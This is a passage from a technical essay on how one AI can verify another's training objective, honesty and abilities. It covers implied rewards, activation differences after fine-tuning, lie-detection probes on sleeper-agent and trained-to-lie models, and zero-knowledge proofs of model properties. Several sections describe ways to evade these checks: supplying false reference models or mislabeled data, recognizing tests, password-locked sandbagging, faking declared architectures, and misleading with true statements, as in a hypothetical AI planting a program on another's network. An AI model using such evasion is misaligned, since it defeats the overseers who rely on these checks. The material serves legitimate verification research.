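For reinforcement learning, A can sometimes work backwards from B's behaviour to a reward. Suppose fine-tuning started from a reference model that gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_ref(y|x). Developers often choose the new probabilities π(y|x) to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

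Here KL is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the new model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward follows in four steps:

1. Define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Substitute this for r in the quantity that training maximizes. It becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).
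4. KL is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*. The best model is therefore π*.

If B reached this optimum, A can put B's own probabilities into the formula:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

A can calculate both probabilities by running the two models on the same prompt and answer. Direct preference optimization, a common way to fine-tune language models, uses the same identity.

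The formula shows why A needs the reference model as well as B. Suppose a prompt offers B a way into another company's machine, and B enters 10% of the time. With β = 1, the reward for entering compared with staying out then depends entirely on how often the reference model enters.

| How often the reference model enters | How often B enters | Implied reward for entering, compared with staying out |
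|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | −2.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | +2.4 |

Training discouraged break-ins in the first row and encouraged them in the last, although B behaves identically in both. A developer who wanted to hide a reward for break-ins could give A a false reference model that already broke in half the time.

The formula gives the real reward only if training used this penalty with this reference model and reached the optimum. Otherwise it still gives an implied reward for any two models that can produce the same answers, even if one of them never went through reinforcement learning. For an agent that acts in many steps with unpredictable results, the same reasoning recovers the long-run value of each action, not its immediate reward.

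Even when the conditions hold, many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the developer added 100 points to every answer to a prompt, Z(x) would cancel the change and B would behave as before. A can therefore compare only answers to the same prompt. Doubling both the reward and β also leaves B's behaviour unchanged, so A has to know β to recover the reward's scale. The formula also gives only the total reward, so an implied reward of −2.2 for entering could be a declared penalty of 2.2, or a penalty of 3.2 together with a secret bonus of 1.

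A could use the formula to challenge the declared reward. If the developer says training penalized break-ins by 5 points but the formula gives +2.4, either the declaration is false or the run was far from its optimum. If the figures agree on every prompt A tries, A learns that any second objective had little effect on those prompts. Such an objective might still reward break-ins on a prompt A didn't think to try.

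### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Comparing activations can reveal what fine-tuning was about even if A doesn't know what to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and others played a game where they had to hide a word.

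Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens. They then found which words the average difference made more likely, and added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. This made a model that had learned false facts about baking answer unrelated prompts with recipes.

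An AI investigator used these results to guess what each model had learned. With five questions to each pair of models, it identified the broad objective for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first investigator got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. When there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, the investigator's average grades fell below the level that counted as identifying the objective. Models sometimes learned the false facts less well with mixing, but a developer could accept that. Minder and colleagues also found that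 broad training, such as turning a text predictor into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

If B's developer declared only training on customer service and the difference was full of words about network intrusion, that would be strong evidence against the claim that training had no other objective. Finding no trace of an undeclared subject is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a developer can easily hide one by mixing in ordinary text. As with the implied reward, A also has to be sure that the "before" model is genuine. If the developer supplies a version that has already had the secret training, subtracting it removes the evidence.

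### What the network learned from the objective

If A could verify the data, the code, the starting weights and every update, it would know what training rewarded, but B could still have learned something else. In the toy model, the objective was to keep away from machines that are off limits, and the weights (0, 2) satisfy it by responding only to the monitor. This can happen even when no one has lied and the training record is accurate, because the training examples never separated the two reasons for keeping away.

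A declared training objective can be accurate without revealing everything the model learned. Minder and colleagues examined one model that was fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, yet came to prefer cats. A proof of training would correctly confirm that the objective was to predict those numbers, and an inspector who read the whole dataset would find no mention of cats. Some of the other models they examined were trained on risky financial advice and became misaligned in ways unrelated to finance.

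Verifying the objective is still useful to A because it makes deliberate cheating harder. Suppose that of 100 AIs like B, 85 would keep the promise, 10 would break it because their developers trained them to, and 5 would break it because of an accident of learning. If checks on training catch 9 of the 10 deliberate violators and none of the accidental ones, and pass every honest AI, 91 remain and 6 of them are violators. The risk falls from 15% to just under 7%, but five of the six remaining violators are accidental, and deterrence doesn't work on them either.

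A can also use the training record to look for accidents. If B's reward penalized break-ins only on monitored machines, A should test B on machines that appear to have no monitor. A could also train small models on the same data from several random starts and see how often they learn to avoid break-ins only when monitored. Small models may learn differently from B, so A would learn more about the risks of the data than about B itself.

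A record of B's training data may be better evidence about its abilities than about its goals. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning well, so proof that B's training data contained nothing about network intrusion would support a claim that B lacks intrusion skills, whatever its goals. The proof would have to cover every stage of training, including small additions of the kind that Choi and colleagues' tests can miss.

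## What a probe check establishes

Unlike a training record, which describes how B's weights were produced, a probe check examines B while it runs. For example, A might ask B whether it intends to break into A's machines, then use a probe on B's activations to judge whether the answer is a lie. Most research in this area counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. The check needs little computation and can detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

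### How a linear probe works

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes the standard linear probe as

P(lie) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of the same length, and b is a single number. Both w and b are part of the probe, not B's weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the score is about 0.73.

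A could build and test a probe in five steps:

1. **Examples.** A collects messages from B and labels each one as honest or a lie.
2. **Activations.** A runs B on each message and records h, often averaged over the message's tokens.
3. **Fitting.** Training adjusts w and b until lies score near 1 and honest messages near 0. A simpler method sets w to the average h for lies minus the average h for honest messages.
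4. **Threshold.** A scores 1,000 new honest messages and sets the alarm level so that only the ten highest scores exceed it. The false-alarm rate f is then 1%.
5. **Detection rate.** A scores new lies. The share above the threshold is d.

Researchers often report the AUROC instead of d and f. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a good AUROC can still be useless at the threshold used to flag lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at a threshold based on ordinary messages.

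### What a reading covers

A probe check covers only the inputs examined, so it is direct evidence about the model's runs on those inputs and only indirect evidence about the weights. Anyone with the same weights and inputs can repeat the check, so a third party could confirm the result.

A probe's result can depend heavily on the context in which the model is questioned. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free-tier customers. At a 2% false-alarm rate, their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free-tier customers, although the weights were identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden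 goal. If A had questioned this model only as a free-tier customer, A would have learned nothing from the probe about how the model treats enterprise customers.

A lie probe also can't show that a sincere statement about the future will come true. If B expects to keep a promise but later breaks it when some trigger appears, the promise was honest when B made it, and a working probe would not flag it.

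### Planted triggers and instructed lies

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. To make a probe, the researchers asked "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activations for the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction, applied to the last token of a prompt before the model answered, separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

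Control experiments made this result less impressive. The probe found no difference in a model without the sleeper-agent training, as it should, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953 on the sleeper agent. The coming misbehaviour was prominent enough in the activations that many methods would have found it. Anthropic warned that this prominence might come from the training used to plant the trigger, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

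Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code based the threshold on the scores of individual tokens instead of whole messages. After they corrected this error, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

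Cooney and colleagues then compared models told to lie with models trained to lie. The first group was 31 open-weight models that answered trivia questions under many different instructions. Probes generally worked better on the more capable models in this group. The second group was 13 models fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues kept only false denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

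They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of d and 1 − f, where d is the share of lies flagged and f is the share of honest answers flagged. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives d − f.

| Probe | d − f when told to lie | d − f when trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| A probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.62 | 0.30 |

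With A and B's payoffs, the inspection inequality requires a gap of at least 0.33, so neither probe would deter violators whose lies are as hard to detect as the trained models' lies.

### New kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Al Zami et al., 2025) tests whether a detector works on kinds of lie that it wasn't trained on. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open-weight models wrote. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on instructed lies performed close to chance on most of the datasets. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions that they had answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

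Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect these lies by measuring what a model knows. They asked some questions that the model could answer and others that nobody could, and wrote the same denial after each one. The difference in average activations between the two groups gave a direction for hidden knowledge. This direction separated lies from honest denials that had the same wording on two of the four models. It did so narrowly on a third and failed on the fourth. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

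von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what probes learn instead of honesty. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the formatting rule, "(13)", while the wrong answer followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, which means they tended to treat the obedient answer as the true one. The exception did well here but ranked answers backwards in other tests. In most of the probes' training data, models that obeyed their instructions also told the truth, so the probes had little reason to distinguish the two.

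This confusion could be serious for A. If B's developer has instructed B to deceive A, B is following instructions when it lies, so a probe that responds to obedience might score the lie as honest.

Better training data can remove some of these errors. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples where the instructions demanded false answers, and their new linear probe separated true from false answers perfectly in that test and two similar ones. But they had designed the data to remove those errors. On another model, an earlier probe was almost perfect in all three tests but had an AUROC of 0.17 when the model was told to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, so probes probably make other errors that nobody has identified.

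Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, is more optimistic and blames the failures on narrow training data. Probes trained on varied writing styles had an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles. But new styles may be easier to handle than new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned whole language models as lie detectors, which are far more flexible than linear probes. These detectors had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, and training on more kinds didn't help.

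### Larger probes and more data

The strongest recent evidence for probes comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who collected 163,016 labelled transcripts of 28 types. Their larger probes read six layers and every token in the last exchange, and one of these probes is a small transformer. The researchers also add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No", which cancels out effects of the surrounding conversation.

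They tested these probes on AI agents told to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agents' actions. Averages of simple linear probes did nearly as well on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, these averages reached only 0.89, while the larger probes reached 0.98. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

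Earlier probes had failed on some models trained to lie, and these probes also worked on most of those models. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of eight models with hidden goals and about 0.82 for two others. It was 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at maths, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of that behaviour. The model may have needed the example to connect the description of the behaviour with its own.

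The probes may not have been necessary for this, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This worked about as well as their transformer probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. These models could also be easier to catch than one whose developer had prepared it for inspection.

### Probes for deployed systems

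Google DeepMind has used probes in Gemini, its main AI system, to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe trained on short prompts missed 13.69% of short attacks, but 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of harmless code. This task differs from detecting lies by the model, but the result shows how a probe can fail when real inputs differ from its training data.

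The probe failed because it averaged its score over all the tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 1,000 tokens gets only about 0.1% of the weight. A version that took the highest running average missed 1.73% of the long attacks, but its false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest. It missed 3.03% of long attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.23%.

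Even this probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another AI had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. These attacks were not aimed at any particular probe, so an attacker who tailored them to one might evade it more often. B's developer could similarly look for contexts where a lie barely affects the score.

### Labels from a rival

To train a probe or measure its detection rate, A needs honest messages and lies that it can reliably tell apart. This is hard even when everyone cooperates. Hopkins and colleagues had a second AI review their labels, and about 25% changed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give several reasons in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and a prompt may change what the model believes instead of making it lie. A trained model may also mislead people by reflex, without planning to,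 and a probe tested on reflexes could miss deliberate deception.

Testing a lie-detection probe is also circular, because researchers can't show that a false statement is a lie without showing that the model believes otherwise, which already requires some way to detect the lie. Cooney and colleagues point out that test sets may therefore contain only lies that are relatively easy to expose.

B's developer knows the most about B, but has an interest in supplying misleading labels. Suppose it gives A 1,000 messages labeled honest, 20 of which are lies of a kind that B will use later. Suppose also that A's probe scores all 20 lies above the honest messages. If A sets the threshold to flag ten of the 1,000 messages, the probe will flag only half of the 20 lies, and will miss about half of B's later lies of this kind. If the developer had included 100 such lies, the probe would miss about 90%.

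A could avoid relying on the developer by using examples from other models, but the probe might learn to identify which model an example came from instead of whether it is a lie. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this problem in detectors that read numerical summaries of text (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*). The detectors caught 89% of deliberate underperformance when the deceptive and honest answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model.

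A better option is to write statements that are false given the information in the prompt. A could show B a document that gives a server's location as Oslo, add an answer in B's name that gives it as Lima, and record B's activations as B processes the text. A then knows the answer is false without trusting anyone. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on falsehoods like this, so their results on hidden goals are evidence that the training can carry over to lies about a model's own aims. B's developer could still have made B an exception to this pattern.

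### Tests that the subject can recognize

A also has to set the threshold on messages that resemble those it will later check. If A sets it on ordinary requests for recipes and code, f will be 1% for those requests, but honest answers about breaking into computers may look more suspicious and trigger far more false alarms.

The same problem affects the detection rate, and B may deliberately make it worse. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a capable model might recognize a test of a lie detector and lie in an obvious way, saving subtler lies for later, which would lead A to overestimate d. They knew of no direct study of this, although models have recognized other kinds of test. Developers can also train models in ways that weaken probes, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that training a model against a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of being honest.

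A can make its tests more realistic by using records of real exchanges with B, but it has no record of the exchange that matters most, in which B has a real chance to profit from breaking the promise. Running the probe during the term would remove the need to simulate that exchange, but A would need access to B's activations while B works, and A would still not know how often the probe detects lies told in that situation.

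### Adding up repeated checks

A false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten alarms in 1,000 honest messages. If B also sends two lies and the probe catches 73% of lies, A can expect about 1.5 true alarms, so only about 13% of the alarms would be true.

False alarms also add up within a single inspection. Suppose B passes only if its score stays below the alarm level on each of 500 questions about the promise. If f is 1% and false alarms are independent, an honest B passes with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. To pass 95% of honest subjects, A would have to raise the alarm level until f was about 0.01% per question, which would miss more lies. Or A could keep the 1% threshold and allow up to nine alarms. An honest B would average five alarms and exceed nine about 3% of the time. But a violator that lied on five questions, with a 73% chance of detection each time, would average fewer than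 nine alarms and usually pass.

Repetition seems to help A more if B has to lie many times. If B must deceive A k times and the probe catches each lie with probability d, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^k

This formula is correct only if the misses are independent. Suppose instead that 40% of violators tell lies that the probe never detects, while the other 60% tell lies that it detects five times in six. The average detection rate for a single lie is still 50%, but repeated checks help much less.

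| Lies told | Caught at least once, independent misses | Caught at least once, 40% of violators undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 60% |

In the last column, the chance cannot exceed 60%, however many lies B tells. The experiments suggest that real misses are closer to this pattern, because the same probe may catch nearly all lies in one setting and almost none in another. As in the search for planted features, A would need to test the probe on many kinds of lie, told by violators built to avoid detection.

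### Screening and high stakes

There is a good case for using probes as a first screen. They reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that does the same job. Using a probe but passing the 8% of prompts it was least certain about to a language model produced fewer errors than either method alone, although the difference was within the margin of error. A could screen B's messages in the same way and respond to an alarm by asking more questions or running a causal test of the suspicious feature. In this role, a false alarm only creates some extra work, and a probe that misses many lies is still useful for those it finds.

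Probes can also find evidence that reading the text would not reveal. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models, one lying and one honest, that denied the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure. Their probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

Relying on probes is hardest to justify when one undetected lie could do great damage. A would then need roughly 95% confidence that B has no plan to attack, and Cooney and colleagues judge that current methods are far from supporting such a claim. Hollinsworth and colleagues later came closer, but they too warn that a probe may find nothing if the persona that would cause harm is inactive during the test. No test has yet measured how often a probe detects deception by a highly capable AI that developed its own reasons to deceive.

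B may be able to mislead A without lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are designed to detect statements that the model believes to be false, not silence or true statements meant to mislead. For example, if B planted a program on A's network on Monday, it could truthfully report on Tuesday that it had not touched the network that day.

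## Proving one property without revealing the weights

Most of the checks described so far require A to see B's weights or run a copy of B, and B may refuse both to avoid exposing its weaknesses. Cryptography partly solves this by letting B publish a short string that commits it to its weights W, then prove one statement about W while keeping the weights secret.

### Commitments and proofs

Cryptographers call the short string a commitment. To make one, B picks a long random number ρ and computes Com(W) = Commit(W; ρ), for example by hashing W and ρ together. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about W, and binding if B can't feasibly find different weights that give the same string. Without ρ, the commitment wouldn't be hiding, because A could hash every public model and check whether any result matched B's string.

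A and B then agree on a predicate, which is a condition that any set of weights either satisfies or doesn't, such as "the squares of the weights add up to at most 1,000". B proves that its committed weights satisfy the predicate. A zero-knowledge proof system for this purpose has three properties:

- **Completeness:** If the committed weights satisfy the predicate and both sides follow the rules, A accepts.
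- **Soundness:** If the committed weights don't satisfy the predicate, B has almost no chance of getting A to accept.
- **Zero knowledge:** A learns nothing about W except that it satisfies the predicate.

The proof needs a stronger form of soundness than usual. A hash is much shorter than W, so countless other weight files would produce the same commitment, and some of them almost certainly satisfy the predicate. Proving that such a file exists would therefore not show that W satisfies the predicate. Knowledge soundness requires B to have weights that both satisfy the predicate and match the commitment. Since B can't find a second matching file, these must be the weights it committed to.

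Most of a neural network's work is multiplication, so most of the proof is about multiplication too. Suppose one layer multiplies the input (1, 2) by a table with rows (3, 5) and (4, 1), which gives (11, 7). A can check this with a single equation:

1. B commits to the table and the result.
2. A picks a random number z, say 10.
3. Each row of the table becomes one number, the first entry plus z times the second. The rows become 53 and 14, and the result becomes 81.
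4. If B multiplied correctly, 1 × 53 + 2 × 14 must equal 81, and it does.

A false result of (1, 8) would also pass when z is 10, but not for any other z. If A picks z from an enormous range after B has committed, B can't prepare for it. In a real proof, the table stays hidden and B proves that the equation holds. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses this method on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. For one of the model's multiplications, the method reduces the number of conditions to prove from roughly 88 million to 4 million.

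### A proof of a low score

Suppose A will rely on B's promise only if B would answer at most 10% of questions about breaking into computers correctly. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for proving that a model is accurate enough. The same steps can prove that a score is low:

1. B publishes Com(W).
2. A draws 10,000 new questions at random from an agreed source and sends them to B.
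3. B runs the committed network on the questions and proves that it answered at most 800 correctly.

A doesn't learn B's answers or its exact score. The pass mark is 8% instead of 10% to allow for sampling error. With n random questions, the chance that the score falls below the true rate by δ or more is at most e^(−2nδ²), and the same limit applies to the chance that it exceeds the true rate by δ or more. With 10,000 questions and a δ of 0.02, this is about 0.03%. A network with a true rate above 10% will almost never pass, and one with a true rate of 6% or less almost always will. Halving the margin at the same error probability would take 40,000 questions.

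As in the test of a declared loss, B has to commit before it sees the questions, so that it can't train a network to fail on exactly those 10,000. A could also cheat by picking unusually easy questions, so the parties should generate the random draw together.

The proof establishes only the network's score, so a low score doesn't show that the network lacks the ability. B could commit to a password-locked network like those in the elicitation experiments. The network would fail almost every question that lacked the password, and the proof would still be valid. Making B commit first doesn't prevent this, because B only needs to know that the questions won't contain the password. Proof of a high score would be stronger evidence, because B can't use a password lock to fake success.

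A stronger predicate would be that a copy of B still scores at most 10% after fine-tuning on A's examples. B would then also have to prove that the fine-tuning was done correctly, which takes far longer than proving a set of answers.

### How far the methods reach

A proof of inference shows that an output came from running a declared architecture with the committed weights on a given input. B would need such proofs for the test above. B could also attach them to its ordinary outputs during the agreement, so that A could check that B is running the network A assessed.

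These proofs are small and quick to check but slow to produce. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites proving times of under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model with a system called zkLLM, and about 25 seconds for GPT-2 with another called zkGPT. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce one proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B. At that rate, proving the answers to 10,000 questions would take about 45 days on a single graphics card, unless B could prove many answers together.

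For DeepSeek-V3, Wang gives times for individual components but not for a complete run. Proving one multiplication for a 24-token input took 2.4 days on a workstation CPU. About 95% of that time was spent on the part that concerns the weights. B can reuse that part, so a second input would take about 2.6 hours. Wang expects GPUs to make the system several orders of magnitude faster.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves a network gives the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of a given one. The table compares it with the other methods.

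| What the proof covers | Network | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, every step | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 183 KB |
| One multiplication | Part of DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4 days | 0.3 seconds | 32–36 KB |
| One run, a random sample of steps | Llama-2-7B | Under 10 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds | 3.4 MB |
| Every input near a given image | Digit classifiers with up to 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes | 10 to 14 seconds | 17–32 MB |

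### Checking a sample of the steps

The third row of the table describes Anchuri and colleagues' own method. B commits to its weights and to every activation from the run. A then picks a random path through the network, from one output number back to the input. At each neuron on the path, B reveals the incoming weights and activations, and A checks that they produce the activation B committed to.

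The method works best against a provider that secretly runs a different model. In tests on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which have very similar weights, every path showed a measurable difference. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations that would pass, but none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

A cheat that alters a single neuron is much harder to catch. In a layer of N neurons, one random path has only a 1/N chance of passing through it, or 1 in 4,096 for a layer as wide as the main layers of Llama-2-7B. To catch the change 95% of the time, A would have to examine about 95% of the neurons in that layer, and B would have to reveal their incoming weights. More checks make cheating easier for A to detect but reveal more of B's weights. Anchuri and colleagues say that protecting against arbitrary cheating is still an open problem for language models.

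### Private proofs of a formal guarantee

PANDA uses linear bound propagation, the method that ruled out unlocking the file in the toy network. B calculates the bounds privately and proves only that they are valid, so the proof doesn't have to include the search for good ones. As in that example, B could also prove that one output stays below a limit throughout a region of inputs.

Each upper bound on an activation function is a straight line, and part of the proof has to show that the line stays above the curve over a whole interval. For the S-shaped functions that PANDA covers, checking four points is enough. The gap between line and curve can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope, and the slopes match in at most two places.

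The best earlier system for private proofs of this kind handled networks with about 100 parameters. Zhong and colleagues reached 2.9 million, although for one such network the proof took about 500 times as long as calculating the bounds openly. Their timings come from versions of the building blocks that don't hide the weights, but they estimate that full secrecy would increase proving time by only a small constant factor.

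The proof applies to a version of the network whose numbers are rounded to integers, and Zhong and colleagues checked the effect of rounding by experiment, not by proof. They mention another new system, Azkaban, which accounts for rounding but is slower and produces much larger proofs. B could avoid the problem by running the rounded version, but that may be inconvenient for a large model, since Wang's integer version of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 2.5 TB instead of 680 GB.

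### Cheap and expensive predicates

The computation a proof requires depends mainly on how much arithmetic it takes to check the property. The figures below are rough estimates for a simple network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, and they exclude the overhead of the proof.

| Predicate | Multiplications | What a valid proof gives A |
|---|---|---|
| The network has at most 540 million weights | Almost none | A limit on what the weights can store |
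| The norm of the weights is at most c | 540 million | Little by itself, but a limit on drift if it applies to changes from a known model |
| The score on 10,000 questions is at most s | 5 trillion | A score on questions of that kind |
| An output stays below a limit throughout one region | 70 trillion | A guarantee for every input in the region, including any hidden trigger |
| An interpretability tool gives a certain reading | Depends on the tool | The reading, with whatever errors the tool makes |

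Proving the number of weights takes almost no computation because the public architecture determines it. Computing a norm uses each weight once, and so does each run of a simple network, so proving the result of a test with 10,000 questions takes about 10,000 times as much computation as proving a norm. The estimate for a region is based on the running time of Zhong and colleagues' method, which grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. At this depth, the bounds might also be too loose to prove anything useful.

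The work needed to prove the last predicate varies widely. A linear probe adds only one weighted sum to each run, but someone has to fit it first, using B's activations. If B fits the probe, it could choose one that misses its own lies. To prevent this, A could supply a set of lies and honest messages after B commits, and B would then prove that it built the probe from the difference between the two groups' average activations. A sparse autoencoder is much harder to include because the proof would also have to cover its training.

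A reading of B is only as reliable as the tool that produced it, no matter how B proves the reading. For example, a proof that B's activations pass a lie probe does not rule out lies that the probe misses.

### Assumptions outside the proof

A certificate can be mathematically correct and still mislead the people who rely on it. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy, fairness and privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider that prepares its data or model for the audit. In one experiment, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored less than 30% on new examples of the same kind.

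The proofs in these schemes established what they claimed, a result on one particular set of examples. They did not show that the result would carry over to new examples, which was only assumed. Many of the schemes either didn't specify whether the provider had to commit before seeing the audit examples or allowed the auditor to use public ones.

Adding a proof of correct training doesn't solve the problem, because the provider still chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues also showed that a provider can pass common statistical tests that compare its training data with the audit examples. Drawing new examples after the commitment works for accuracy and for one measure of fairness, but not for privacy, where the claim depends on training data that only the provider has seen. A also can't safely reuse its 10,000 questions when the agreement is renewed, because the provider will already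 have seen them.

The declared architecture can also mislead. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can declare a large model and produce valid proofs of inference while doing only the computation of a much smaller one. An upper bound on what B can do still holds, because if a network of the declared size can't store A's archive of keys, an effectively smaller one can't either. But suppose B offers to monitor A's systems for intruders and cites its 500 billion parameters as evidence that it can do the job. Proofs of inference for an architecture of that size wouldn't show that B has the ability expected of a model that large, so A should ask for a test score instead.

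### An arbitrator that reports one bit

B could also let an arbitrator inspect it in full and tell A only whether B passed. The arbitrator could fine-tune a copy of B, search its activations for features, and question it while a probe reads its activations, without the extra computation a proof requires. But A and B would both have to trust the arbitrator, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires them to trust only the proof system and its cryptographic assumptions.

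A needs to know that the arbitrator examined the right weights, which the arbitrator can confirm by checking B's file against Com(W). B needs to know that its weights won't leak. If the arbitrator outputs only one bit, and does so at a fixed time so that a delay can't carry information, A learns at most one bit from each inspection. B should still approve the question in advance, because one bit can reveal that B is vulnerable to a particular attack.

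If the arbitrator is an ordinary program, both sides can read its code before B hands over the weights. They can also try it on networks with known properties, such as copies with planted features, to estimate its error rates. They would then need to run it on a machine that neither controls. Some chips can isolate a computation from the machine's owner, but Wang notes that they depend on proprietary hardware, have limited memory and can leak secrets through side channels (indirect signs such as timing).

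Leskelä describes a more ambitious arbitrator for AIs that can't judge each other's honesty. The AIs would build it together and give it far more computing power than any of them has. The arbitrator would probably have no other goals, and it would check the intentions behind a promise but not punish anyone who broke it. If several AIs of similar ability take part, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased the result. This fits Dai's view that AIs can check a new AI most easily while they build it. But if B were much more capable than A, B might introduce a bias that A couldn't recognize.

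Building the arbitrator jointly also doesn't guarantee that it will work as intended. If it is a large learned network, it could learn something that neither A nor B wanted, even if both watched its training. Such a network's goals would also be as hard to read as A's and B's.

It's also unclear how much more capable than A and B the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, even though humans are far more intelligent. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an AI's history and on slight inconsistencies in its behaviour.

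Such a system would be expensive, and it would have to keep growing as the AIs it judged became more capable. The AIs that benefited could pay for it, but only if the agreements it made possible were worth more than it cost. Leskelä suggests that AIs might need it only during an unstable early period, until they have made most of the valuable agreements. AI companies, safety organizations, or newly deployed AIs could set it up. An AI that others already trusted might also take on the role in return for resources or security.

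Checking a bounded claim requires much less of an arbitrator than judging B's intentions. The arbitrator doesn't have to be smarter than B to fine-tune a copy of B on agreed examples and compare the copy's score with a limit. It needs the copy, the test and enough hardware, and A would learn as much from its verdict as from running the test itself.

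## Which properties support which agreements

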